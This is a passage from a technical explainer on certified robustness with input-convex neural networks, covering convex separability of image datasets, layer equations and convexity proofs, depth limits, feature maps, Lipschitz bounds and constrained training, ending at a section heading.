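The last row has the dimensions of the cat and dog data, and its bound is effectively zero. The guarantee of certain separability requires 10,000 coordinates, so it does not apply either. The theorem therefore does not explain why the CIFAR-10 classes are separable.

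Sharper results for random data do cover these dimensions. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, all of them are corners of their convex hull with more than 99% probability. A corner is never a weighted average of the other points, so any division of such a dataset into two classes is convexly separable in both directions. In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) extended this to other distributions and improved the estimates. For uniform data in a 1,000-dimensional cube, one of their bounds allows 340 million points at the same probability. Their sharpest bound for the cube implies that 50 dimensions are enough for 10,000 points, the number of cat and dog images combined.

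Unlike uniform noise, photographs have neighbouring pixels that tend to be similar, and Grechuk and colleagues warn that a dataset's true dimension can be much lower than its number of features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found in simulations that the dimension that matters for convex hulls is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Points along a single curve behaved like high-dimensional data if the curve bent through many dimensions. High dimension is therefore a plausible explanation for why the cats and dogs are separable, but the evidence that they are separable is still the reconstruction test.

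The data are less likely to pass this test when the classifier reads only a few features. Balestriero and colleagues reduced CIFAR images to a few random linear combinations of their pixels and checked how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, with all ten classes together. The share was 89% with 10 combinations, 41% with 20 and 15% with 30. The hull of one class is smaller than the hull of all ten, but the trend is the same, so protected examples are more likely to lie inside the hull of the unprotected ones when there are fewer features.

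The random-data results also mean that a defender can infer less from a pass. The labels in those datasets are meaningless, yet the classes are still separable. With thousands of features, a pass may therefore reflect the number of features rather than a real difference between the classes. A failure is more informative because it rules out a perfect fit.

### Fitting the training data is not generalising

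Using the hull of the training dogs as the unprotected region would give perfect training accuracy and the largest possible radii for the training cats, but the classifier would label every dog in the test set as a cat. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in CIFAR-10, and in the MNIST set of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull of the full training set. The hull of the training dogs is part of that larger hull, so every test dog lies outside it too.

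A useful region has to extend beyond the hull, which reduces the radii. If the defender adds a margin of width t around the hull, the region remains convex and every training cat's exact ℓ2 radius falls by t. With a margin of 2, the typical cat's ceiling drops from 6.65 to 4.65, and cats that were less than 2 from the hull become errors. The defender cannot tell from the reconstruction test how wide the margin has to be, because that depends on how far new unprotected examples fall from the old ones. This distance can be estimated only from data held out of training.

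There is some evidence that the hulls of real classes carry over to new examples. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work that identified new MNIST digits with more than 98.5% accuracy, using their distances to the hulls of the ten digit classes in a reduced space of 100 dimensions. But that method compares distances to several hulls, much as the two-sided polytope classifier compares two scores, whereas an input-convex classifier has only one convex region. Kantchelian and colleagues also warn that classes in high dimensions may be perfectly separable but only by a very small margin, so the classifier may do poorly on new data.

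On the task of telling cats from dogs, the convex networks of Pfrommer and colleagues reached a test accuracy of only 57.3% with cats as the protected class, when guessing would give 50%. These networks had no feature map and were trained without shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Their training accuracy was also well below the 100% that the theory allows.

### What happens when the classes are swapped

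Protecting dogs instead of cats raised the test accuracy of the same kind of network to 63.9%. The reconstruction test did not predict this difference, since both directions had passed it. In a separate comparison that did include shifted and mirrored copies, protecting dogs again gave about 7 percentage points more accuracy. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers added a feature map.

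The choice of protected class mattered much less on handwritten digits. Pfrommer and colleagues trained an input-convex network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different MNIST digits and recorded the median certified radius for the protected digit. If one network could certify a digit well against another, the network trained with the roles reversed generally could too. The most notable exceptions were the pairs 1 and 9, and 4 and 8, where the radii depended on which digit was protected. They do not explain these exceptions and leave open how a class's characteristics affect its certificates.

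The difficulty of the pair mattered more than its order. Pairs that included a 0 or a 1 were typically easy, while 3 and 8, 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9 were among the hardest. To make 90 training runs feasible, the researchers cut each run from 60 passes through the data to 10, so some of the radii might have grown with longer training. MNIST is also an easy dataset, on which even a simple convex network separates 3 from 8 with high accuracy. The results for cats and dogs suggest that direction matters more when the classes are hard to tell apart. A defender who is free to choose which class to protect can train a network in each direction and compare the radii and accuracy on held-out data.

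## Building a network that is convex in its input

If a dataset passes the separability test, a suitable convex score exists, but the defender still has to find one. The certificate requires the score to be convex everywhere, including far from the training data. Amos and colleagues' sign restrictions on the weights guarantee this for any weights that satisfy them.

### The layer equations

With input x and k hidden layers, the network computes

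z₁ = σ(V₀x + b₀)

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢx + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1

g(x) = Wₖzₖ + Vₖx + bₖ

Here zᵢ is the list of outputs of hidden layer i, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The matrices Wᵢ carry values from one hidden layer to the next, while V₁ to Vₖ connect the input directly to the later layers. The score is convex if every entry of every Wᵢ is zero or positive and σ is convex and nondecreasing. The biases bᵢ and the weights in the Vᵢ can have any sign. Amos and colleagues also allow an activation on the output, but Pfrommer and colleagues leave it out, which lets the score go below zero.

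The earlier two-input example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − 1, is a network of this kind with one hidden layer. Its hidden weights W₁ are both 1, and it has no direct connection from the input to the output.

The proof of convexity works through the network one layer at a time.

1. Each entry of V₀x + b₀ is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its graph is flat, so it is convex whatever the signs of the weights.
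2. If every entry of zᵢ is convex, so is every entry of Wᵢzᵢ, because multiplying by nonnegative weights and adding both preserve the inequality that defines convexity. Adding the affine term Vᵢx + bᵢ preserves it too.
3. If h is convex, so is σ(h), because σ(h(θx + (1 − θ)y)) ≤ σ(θh(x) + (1 − θ)h(y)) ≤ θσ(h(x)) + (1 − θ)σ(h(y)). The first inequality holds because h is convex and σ is nondecreasing, and the second because σ is convex.

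Applying step 3 to the first layer shows that z₁ is convex. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows the same for each later hidden layer, and step 2 alone then shows that the output is convex.

ReLU meets both conditions on σ, as does leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The S-shaped sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is nondecreasing but not convex. Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, point out that a sigmoid on the final output still leaves the decision boundary convex, since it preserves the order of the scores. But the certificate must use the score from before the sigmoid. For example, if the score is g(x) = x, the true distance from x = 10 to the boundary is 10. After a sigmoid, the output exceeds its threshold of 0.5 by almost 0.5, but its slope is only about 0.000045, so the formula would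 give a radius of about 11,000.

### What one negative weight does

Consider a network with one input and two hidden layers of one unit each:

g(x) = ReLU(7 + x + 3·ReLU(x)) − 1

The network's unprotected region is all x ≤ −6. At x = −1, the score is 5 and the slope is 1, so the certified radius is 5, which is also the exact distance to the region.

Changing the hidden weight from 3 to −3 makes the certificate false. The score stays the same for negative x, so the formula still gives a radius of 5 at x = −1. For positive x, however, the score is now 6 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 3, only 4 away from x = −1. The unprotected region has split into two pieces, x ≤ −6 and x ≥ 3.

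A network can have negative weights and still be convex. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which is convex. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) worked out when a negative weight breaks convexity. Suppose that at some input to a network with one hidden layer, a single unit switches on while the others stay as they are. Crossing that point changes the network's slope by the unit's output weight times its input weights. A convex function's slope along the direction of travel can never fall, so the output weight cannot be negative. This rule doesn't apply to ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) because both units switch at x = 0. Gagneux and colleagues also give a procedure that checks the convexity of small networks exactly, which is unnecessary under the sign restriction.

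### Direct connections from the input

An ordinary network can carry an input to a later layer unchanged, using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This requires a negative hidden weight, which an input-convex network does not allow, so Amos and colleagues added direct connections from the input to later layers. In *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018) give the example |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x, where the last term is a direct connection with weight −1. Their version feeds the network both x and −x and makes every weight nonnegative. It can compute the same functions, since a weight of −1 on x is equivalent to a weight of 1 on −x.

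Sivaprasad and colleagues carry values forward without the direct connections by using the exponential linear unit, an activation that lets some negative values through. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy (2021) note in *CDiNN* that biases can also carry values forward if the inputs are bounded. The network adds a constant large enough to keep a value positive, passes the sum through the ReLUs and subtracts the constant at the end.

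Some weights on the input need to be negative. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that if the weights on the input are nonnegative too, no network, however large, can approximate the maximum of two numbers on the unit square beyond a fixed accuracy. When both inputs of such a network increase, no entry of its gradient can fall. But the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) at (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 1) at (0.6, 0.9), so its first entry falls although both inputs rise.

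### Convolutions and other layers

Image networks use several kinds of layer besides the fully connected one, and most can keep convexity.

| Part | What it does | Condition after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | applies one small set of weights, a filter, across the whole image | nonnegative filter weights |
| Identity skip | adds a layer's input to its output | none |
| Max-pooling | takes the largest value in a window | none |
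| Batch normalisation | shifts and rescales each value | positive scale, fixed statistics |

A convolution is a weighted sum, so it follows the same rule as any hidden layer. An identity skip preserves convexity because it adds a convex function with weight 1. Taking the maximum of several convex functions also preserves convexity.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples, so the score for one image depends on the others. In normal use the software fixes both at stored values, and the layer becomes an affine function whose slope has the sign of the scale. The certificate applies to the network in this mode. Layer normalisation, a common alternative, always computes these statistics from the current input, so it does not preserve convexity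 in general. Neither does multiplying two hidden values together, as attention layers do.

Pfrommer and colleagues used two designs. The simpler one has two hidden layers of 200 and 50 ReLU units, with direct connections from the input. They trained it to distinguish the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, and to classify files in Malimg, a collection of malware stored as 512×512 greyscale images with one pixel per byte. If every later layer has a direct connection, as in the equations above, the MNIST network has about 207,000 parameters, of which only 10,050 must be nonnegative.

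For harder images, the researchers built convolutional networks. One has three convolutional layers with 4 channels each and distinguishes shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The other has five layers with 16 channels each and distinguishes cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Both use identity skips around every convolution after the first instead of direct connections. Only the first convolution can have negative weights, and enlarging its filters generally improved the results. Its filters are 5×5 for the clothing and 11×11 for the cats and dogs, while the later layers use 3×3 filters.

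### What these networks can represent

Chen and colleagues proved that input-convex ReLU networks can approximate any Lipschitz convex function to any accuracy on a compact (closed and bounded) set. The Lipschitz condition doesn't exclude any convex function that is finite everywhere, because every such function is Lipschitz on a bounded set.

The proof first replaces the function with the maximum of finitely many affine functions a₁, …, a_K, such as its tangents at many points. It then builds a network that computes this maximum exactly. One way to do so is

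z₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + a₂ − a₃), and so on, with output z_{K−1} + a_K.

The sum z₁ + a₂ is the larger of a₁ and a₂, z₂ + a₃ is the largest of a₁, a₂ and a₃, and each further layer adds one more function to the maximum. All the hidden weights are 1, and the affine terms enter through direct connections from the input.

This construction uses about one ReLU per affine piece, but a network can often use far fewer. The function |x₁| + … + |x_K| has a different slope for each combination of signs, so it has 2^K affine pieces, yet one layer of K ReLUs can compute it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend training a network over fitting the affine pieces directly.

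A close approximation to the score does not guarantee correct labels. Suppose the score is the distance to the unprotected region, which is zero throughout that region. A network that overestimated it by a millionth everywhere would flag every legitimate message. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this by lowering the true score by ε/2 and approximating the result to within ε/2. The network's score is then always below the true one, but by less than ε, so every unprotected input keeps its label. Errors can occur only on protected inputs with a true score below ε, and on a compact set the total volume of these inputs shrinks to zero as ε does.

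On a finite, convexly separable dataset, the fit is perfect once ε is smaller than the lowest true score of any protected training example.

These proofs show that such a network exists, but training may not find it. Pfrommer and colleagues trained input-convex networks on the original CIFAR-10 cats and dogs and reached a training accuracy of 73.4% with cats protected and 77.2% with dogs protected, although an input-convex network can fit the training data perfectly in both cases. They leave reaching 100% as an open problem.

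### How much depth a convex network needs

The construction above needs many layers, and for some functions this is unavoidable. Bakaev and colleagues proved that an input-convex ReLU network needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are. But if the weights can have any sign, two hidden layers are enough to reproduce any ReLU network exactly, as Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*.

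The sign restriction can require extra layers, as it does for the maximum of four numbers. An ordinary network can compute p, the larger of the first two, and q, the larger of the last two, in one layer, and then combine them in a second as q + ReLU(p − q). The second step subtracts q, a hidden value, which an input-convex network cannot do. It has to update a running maximum with one number at a time, which takes three layers.

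In the general proof, Bakaev and colleagues represent a convex, piecewise linear function by the convex hull of its slopes. For the maximum of three numbers this hull is a triangle, and for n numbers it is a simplex, the equivalent shape with n corners. Adding two functions adds every point of one hull to every point of the other, and a ReLU adds at most one corner. A simplex can be a sum of shapes only if each is a scaled copy of it or a single point, so addition does not help to build one. The network has to start from a single point and add the other n − 1 corners one layer at a time.

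The gap is large even with few inputs. For every k, Bakaev and colleagues found a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary network computes with two hidden layers but no input-convex network computes with k. With a single hidden layer there is no gap. Gagneux and colleagues proved that if an ordinary network with one hidden layer computes a convex function, an input-convex network of the same width can compute it too. This stops being true at two hidden layers. Their example has two units in each:

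ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − 1) + ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂).

The function is convex despite the weight of −1 on h₁. The first unit is active only when h₂ exceeds 1 + h₁. The second unit is then active too, so its weight of 2 on h₁ outweighs the −1. No input-convex network with two hidden layers of two units can compute this function.

Part of the limitation comes from using only ReLUs. *On Minimal Depth in Neural Networks* (Valerdi, 2024) shows that if each unit can take the maximum of two sub-networks, computing the maximum of n numbers needs only log₂ n layers, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers that is 10 layers, compared with 1,023 with only ReLUs. Max-pooling over all of them would take a single step. But Valerdi also found that, even with two-way maximum units, no fixed depth is enough for every convex piecewise linear function of four or more inputs.

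These lower bounds are about computing a function exactly at every input. They do not limit how closely a shallower network can approximate it, and a classifier only needs the right sign. One hidden layer can already produce any unprotected region with finitely many flat faces. If the region consists of the inputs where a₁, …, a_K are all at most zero, the score

g(x) = ReLU(a₁(x)) + … + ReLU(a_K(x))

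is zero inside the region and positive everywhere else. A single hidden layer with one unit per training cat could therefore fit the CIFAR-10 cats and dogs perfectly, using the separating planes from the reconstruction test. The poor training accuracy thus cannot be due to a lack of depth alone.

Depth can still affect the certificate, because different scores for the same region give different radii. Suppose the unprotected region is where x₁ and x₂ are both at most zero. The table compares two scores for this region at the input (3, 1).

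| Norm | Radius from ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | Radius from max(x₁, x₂) | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 2.83 | 3 | 3.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The sum is better in ℓ1 and the maximum is better in the other two norms. There is therefore little reason to aim for the theorem's n − 1 layers. It is more useful to start with one or two hidden layers and add more only if they improve accuracy or radii on held-out data.

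### More than two classes

Networks for several classes usually compute one score per class and pick the highest. As with two classes, making every score convex loses the certificate, because the decision depends on differences between scores, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex. Sivaprasad and colleagues used this design and obtained nonconvex decision regions, which suited their aim of accurate classification. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy cite a theorem that every twice-differentiable function is a difference of two convex functions, so a decision rule of this form can have almost any shape.

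Pfrommer and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to make the protected class's score g₁ convex and every other score gᵢ concave, where each concave score is the negated output of a convex network. Subtracting a concave function is the same as adding a convex one, so each difference g₁ − gᵢ is convex. The defender computes a radius from each difference and reports the smallest, which takes one gradient for every other class.

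This design can handle some data that a single convex score cannot. The earlier filter based on message length failed because spam of about 400 words lay between notes of about 100 and newsletters of about 1,000. If notes and newsletters are separate classes, each can have its own convex region. Let spam score 0, notes 50 − |x − 100| and newsletters 200 − |x − 1,000|, where x is the number of words. At 400 words, spam leads notes by 250 and newsletters by 400, and both differences have slopes of size 1. The certified radius is therefore 250 words. This is exact, because the spam would have to shrink to 150 words to pass as a note. However, the defender needs training labels for each group.

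The other fix is a cascade, in which a convex classifier first separates the protected class from everything else and a second classifier of any kind makes the finer distinctions. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on Malimg, with 24 malware families together as the protected class. The first stage separates malware from clean files, and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, then classifies the malware by family. Overall accuracy was 96.5%. Certified radii differed between families, and families with large radii in one norm tended to have large radii in the others.

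The "clean" files in this test were another malware family, Allaple.A, because licensing generally prevents researchers from distributing ordinary programs. The 96.5% therefore measures how well the cascade tells malware families apart, and its accuracy on real clean software could be quite different. The certificate also covers only the first stage. It guarantees that a small change cannot make a detected file pass as clean, but the same change might make the second stage name the wrong family.

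## Adding a feature map in front of the convex network

An input-convex network of any width or depth cannot protect a cluster of inputs surrounded by the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this limitation by transforming the input first. Their feature-convex classifier computes the score g(φ(x)), where g is a convex function and φ is a feature map with a finite Lipschitz constant, Lip(φ), in the chosen norm. The score is convex in the features φ(x) but not necessarily in x, so the unprotected region can have dents, holes or separate pieces. An input-convex classifier is the special case in which φ leaves the input unchanged.

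The certified radius becomes

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) ‖∇g(φ(x))‖∗)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the features. The proof needs one step more than before. Let s be this gradient, or any subgradient at a kink, and let δ be a change smaller than r(x). The tangent and Hölder inequalities, applied to the features, give

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖s‖∗‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

The added step is the bound ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Lip(φ)‖δ‖, which follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The new score is therefore at least g(φ(x)) − ‖s‖∗Lip(φ)‖δ‖, which is positive because ‖δ‖ is less than r(x). Dividing by Lip(φ) turns a certified radius for changes to the features into one for changes to the input.

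### Adding absolute values

Pfrommer and colleagues use the simple map φ(x) = (x, |x|), which appends the absolute value of each coordinate to the input. A coordinate's absolute value changes by no more than the coordinate itself. In ℓ1, the changes to the two halves add up, so the map's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. In ℓ2, their squares add up, which gives √2, and in ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, which gives 1.

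This is enough to protect the cluster inside the ring in the earlier example, where the cluster lies within distance 1 of the origin and the ring is at distance 3. The score 2 − |x1| − |x2| is an affine function of the features, so it is convex in them. On the cluster, |x1| + |x2| is at most √2, so the score is at least 0.58. On the ring, the sum is at least 3, so the score is at most −1. The unprotected region is everything outside the diamond |x1| + |x2| = 2.

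In the original space, the centre (0, 0) is the midpoint of the ring points (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The feature map sends the centre to (0, 0, 0, 0), but the midpoint of the two ring points' features is (0, 0, 3, 0), so averaging them no longer reconstructs the centre. A defender can run the same reconstruction test on the features of any dataset. Since these features include x itself, adding the absolute values never makes separable classes inseparable.

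The map helps only where some input coordinate changes sign. As long as every coordinate keeps its sign, |x| is an affine function of x, so the score is convex in x. If the cluster and ring were centred on (10, 10), all the inputs would be positive and the map would not help. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative either, so for the photographs Pfrommer and colleagues use φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average value of each colour channel. Subtracting μ does not change the Lipschitz constants.

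A shift like this also fixes the earlier spam filter based on message length. With μ = 550, the score 350 − |x − 550| flags messages between 200 and 900 words long, so it catches the 400-word spam and passes the shorter notes and longer newsletters. The filter no longer needs separate labels for the two kinds of legitimate mail.

### A sharper radius for this map

At 400 words, this filter's score is 200, and the true distance to the unprotected region is also 200 words. The formula gives radii of 100 words in ℓ1, 141 in ℓ2 and 200 in ℓ∞, even though the three norms are identical for a single input number. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are valid but needlessly conservative.

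The same thing happens with two inputs. The score 1 − |x1| − |x2| is 0.7 at (0.2, 0.1), and its gradient with respect to the four features is (0, 0, −1, −1). The dual norms of this gradient are 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. Multiplying them by the respective Lipschitz constants 2, √2 and 1 gives 2 each time, so the radius is 0.7/2 = 0.35 in all three norms.

The Lipschitz constant allows for a change that does equal damage through a number and through its absolute value, but this score depends only on the absolute values. A sharper bound, which is not in the 2023 paper, comes from treating each input number separately. Let aᵢ be the gradient's entry for xᵢ and bᵢ its entry for |xᵢ|. Changing xᵢ by δᵢ moves each of these two features by at most |δᵢ|, so it lowers the tangent by at most (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)|δᵢ|. Writing cᵢ = |aᵢ| + |bᵢ| and applying Hölder's inequality to the total gives

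r(x) = g(φ(x)) / ‖c‖∗

with no separate Lipschitz constant. In the example c is (1, 1), and the new radii are exact.

| Norm | Radius using Lip(φ) | Radius using c | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | 0.35 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The sharper radius is never smaller than the original and takes no extra passes through the network. It can be up to twice as large in ℓ1 and up to √2 times as large in ℓ2. The gain is greatest when, for each input number, the score is sensitive to either xᵢ or |xᵢ| but not both. In ℓ∞ the two radii are equal because both formulas divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

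The sharper radius can still fall short of the true distance. The score 1 − (x + |x|)/2 equals 1 − ReLU(x). At x = −2, the score and c are both 1, so the radius is 1. The true distance is 3, because the score stays at 1 until x = 0 and reaches zero at x = 1.

For both formulas, backpropagation has to stop at the features. The score may not be convex in x, so using its gradient with respect to x can produce a false certificate. For example, the score 2 + x − 2|x| is 1.9 at x = 0.1, and its slope with respect to x is −1, which would give a radius of 1.9. But the score reaches zero at x = −2/3, which is 0.77 away. The gradient with respect to the features is (1, −2), so c is 3 and the correct radius is 0.63.

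Other fixed maps can work in the same way. The square x² has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers, but between 0 and 1 its slope never exceeds 2. A certificate based on this constant covers every change that keeps the pixels in their valid range.

### The effect on cats and dogs

Pfrommer and colleagues trained their convex convolutional network on CIFAR-10's cat and dog images with and without the feature map. The map raised clean accuracy whichever animal they protected, but generally made the certified radii smaller. It also largely closed the accuracy gap between protecting dogs and protecting cats.

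The map also doubled the input channels from three to six, which doubled the weights in the first convolution, so the larger layer may account for some of the extra accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the smaller radii to the Lipschitz factor. This factor halves every ℓ1 radius, but it is 1 in ℓ∞, so it cannot explain a reduction there. The sharper bound would recover some of the lost radius in ℓ1 and ℓ2. How much depends on how the trained network divides its gradient between the pixels and their absolute values.

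The networks for two of the other three datasets, MNIST and the Malimg malware images, reached high accuracy without a map, and on the third, the Fashion-MNIST shirts, a map made little difference. It therefore makes sense to train without a map first and add one only if the accuracy is too low.

### Learned invertible maps

A fixed map can help only if its shape suits the data. Training φ together with g would fit the map's shape to the data. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest more sophisticated feature maps for future research, but no published work appears to have trained one for this certificate. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* comes closest in purpose. It learns a transformation of malware features together with a classifier, but its guarantee comes from monotonicity rather than convexity.

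Researchers have put trained networks in front of convex ones for other reasons. In *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Nesterov, Arend Torres and colleagues (2022) wanted to explore the inputs for which a network predicts the same value, such as molecules with the same chemical property. One can move smoothly between such inputs only if they form a connected set. To ensure this, the researchers pass the input through an invertible network and then a convex one.

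The same construction keeps a classifier's unprotected region connected if φ is a continuous bijection from the input space to a feature space of the same dimension. The unprotected region is convex in feature space, so it is a single piece without holes. Inverting φ can stretch and bend this region but cannot split it or create holes in it. *Input Invex Neural Network* (Sapkota and Bhattarai, 2021) describes an invertible map as one that morphs space without folding it.

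The map (x, |x|) gives different inputs different features, but it is not invertible in this sense because most points in its larger feature space correspond to no input. When the input is a single number, it maps the number line to a V in the plane. A half-plane can contain the outer parts of both arms but not the corner, so the unprotected region can be in two pieces.

This difference matters for the cluster inside the ring. An invertible map cannot protect the cluster, because a region without holes that contains the whole ring also contains everything inside it. The map could still fit a finite sample by leaving a protected corridor through a gap between the ring examples, but the classifier would then wrongly flag any new ring input in that corridor.

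Invertible maps can still help a lot with other shapes. On a two-dimensional dataset of spirals, Sapkota and Bhattarai obtained 82.5% accuracy with a convex network and 100% with an invertible network followed by a convex cone. On Fashion-MNIST, with one convolutional classifier per type of clothing, the convex network reached 81.3%, the invertible version 89.8%, and an ordinary network 87.8%. They caution that these comparisons are not direct because the invertible networks had a different architecture.

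However, a feature map may make training harder. Nesterov and colleagues found that training it together with the convex network often led to poor local optima and to overly complex feature maps that extrapolated badly. To keep the feature map simpler, they used a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise inside the network.

### The cost of bending space

A certificate also requires a proven limit on how much φ can stretch distances. Sapkota and Bhattarai used an invertible residual network, in which each layer adds to its input a correction with Lipschitz constant c < 1. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + c, and the bounds for successive layers multiply. With c = 0.9 and ten layers, the bound is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The true constant may be far smaller, but the formula has to divide by the proven bound.

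Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, give much tighter bounds for a new kind of invertible network, the BiLipNet. Its design guarantees that it scales the ℓ2 distance between any two inputs by a factor between μ and ν, both set in advance (μ here is unrelated to the channel average). They call the ratio ν/μ the distortion. They then apply a convex quadratic function to the features to learn functions that are easy to minimise, not to certify a classifier.

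The distortion also limits how conservative a certificate can be. Suppose g is the ℓ2 distance in feature space to the unprotected region, so its gradient has length 1. If an input's true distance to the unprotected region is D, its distance in feature space is at least μD. The certificate divides the feature-space distance by ν, so the certified radius is at least D divided by the distortion. With a distortion of 2, the certified radius is at least half the true distance.

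Low distortion also restricts the shapes the classifier can learn. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses the same networks to prove that controlled systems are stable, and notes that the ratio of μ to ν constrains the shape of the sublevel sets. If the unprotected region is a ball in feature space, its boundary in input space can be at most ν/μ times as far from the centre in one direction as in another. With a distortion of 1, the map can only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale the input, so the unprotected region stays convex and the map adds no new shapes.

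These bounds apply only to ℓ2. The gradient of g can be used with any norm, but the last step of the proof also requires a Lipschitz constant in that norm. Without one, a defender has to convert the ℓ2 radius, and the resulting ℓ∞ radius is considerably smaller.

### Deep feature maps and the Lipschitz limit

A feature map does not have to be invertible, so φ could in principle be almost any deep network with a known Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very pessimistic one for a normally trained network. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply values that all depend on the input.

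This problem affects attempts to certify classifiers built on large pretrained networks. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) identifies languages from a transformer's features and gives its certificates mainly in feature space, since Lipschitz bounds for deep transformer encoders can be highly pessimistic. A feature-space certificate alone does not guarantee robustness to changes in the audio, because a tiny change to a recording could move its features a long way. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) likewise notes that, for image classifiers, a feature-space radius carries over to the input only with an independently justified Lipschitz bound.

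A more promising choice for φ is a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances. Combined with activations such as ReLU, these layers give a network of any depth a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then g(φ(x)) divided by the ℓ2 norm of the gradient of g at φ(x).

If g is affine, all the nonlinearity is in φ. For g(z) = w·z + b, the gradient is w everywhere and the radius becomes

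r(x) = (w·φ(x) + b) / (Lip(φ)‖w‖∗).

The denominator is a Lipschitz constant for the whole score, so this is an ordinary Lipschitz certificate. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses such a classifier to create test problems with known answers for verification software. The classifier's feature map is a stack of convolutional blocks that each shrink ℓ∞ distances, followed by a linear output.

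In this limiting case, the certificate is two-sided. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the score can rise as well as fall, so replacing the numerator with the score's absolute value also certifies unprotected inputs. A curved g loses the guarantee for unprotected inputs, but the denominator includes only its slope at the certified input, so g can be much steeper elsewhere without reducing that input's radius.

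## Training a convex classifier

A defender trains an input-convex network much like any other, using backpropagation and gradient descent on small batches of labelled examples. Pfrommer and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes. A protected example with score g adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the loss and an unprotected one adds log(1 + e^g), so training raises protected scores and lowers unprotected ones. The routine differs from ordinary training in that the software must keep the hidden weights nonnegative and cannot start from the usual random weights.

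### Keeping the weights nonnegative

The simplest method is projection, which Amos and colleagues used. It sets every negative hidden weight to zero after each update. Its drawback is that training never settles which weights are zero. Even when the average gradient pushes a weight down to zero, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of that average, and some batches push the weight back up. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A Lift for Input-Convex Neural Net Training*, analyses a single weight of this kind. If the average push is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, each stay at zero lasts about six steps. A lower learning rate keeps the weight closer to zero but does not lengthen these stays. This does not affect the certificate, because the network is convex whether the weight is zero or slightly above it.

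Another option is to compute each hidden weight from an unconstrained number u, using the softplus function log(1 + e^u), which is always positive. Training adjusts u, so projection is unnecessary. But the gradient with respect to u is multiplied by the slope of softplus, which shrinks exponentially as u falls. At u = −2.94, the weight is about 0.05 and only 5% of the gradient remains. At u = −10, only 0.005% remains. Siahkoohi uses "shoulder" for the region where 5% or less remains, and weights there barely change. If the loss has to rise before it can fall further, only the noise between batches can move the weight past the rise, and the small slope shrinks that noise too. The expected time to get past the rise grows exponentially as the noise weakens.

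Other formulas have similar problems. If the weight is e^u, the slope equals the weight, so small weights also stall. Squaring u, as Nesterov and colleagues do, gives a slope of zero at u = 0 and can create false stopping points. Some researchers only add a penalty for negative weights to the loss, but this can leave some weights slightly negative, so it is not enough for a certificate.

Sivaprasad and colleagues tried zeroing negative weights, taking absolute values and shifting the weights, but got their best results by replacing each negative weight w with exp(w − 5) after every update. They subtract 5 because exp(w) is near 1 when w is near zero, so a tiny negative weight would otherwise become a large positive one. With the subtraction, it becomes about 0.0067. The drawback is that a weight the gradient keeps pushing down cannot settle at zero, because it jumps back up each time it goes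 negative. A weight at −1, for example, becomes 0.0025.

### The lift and its test on CIFAR-10

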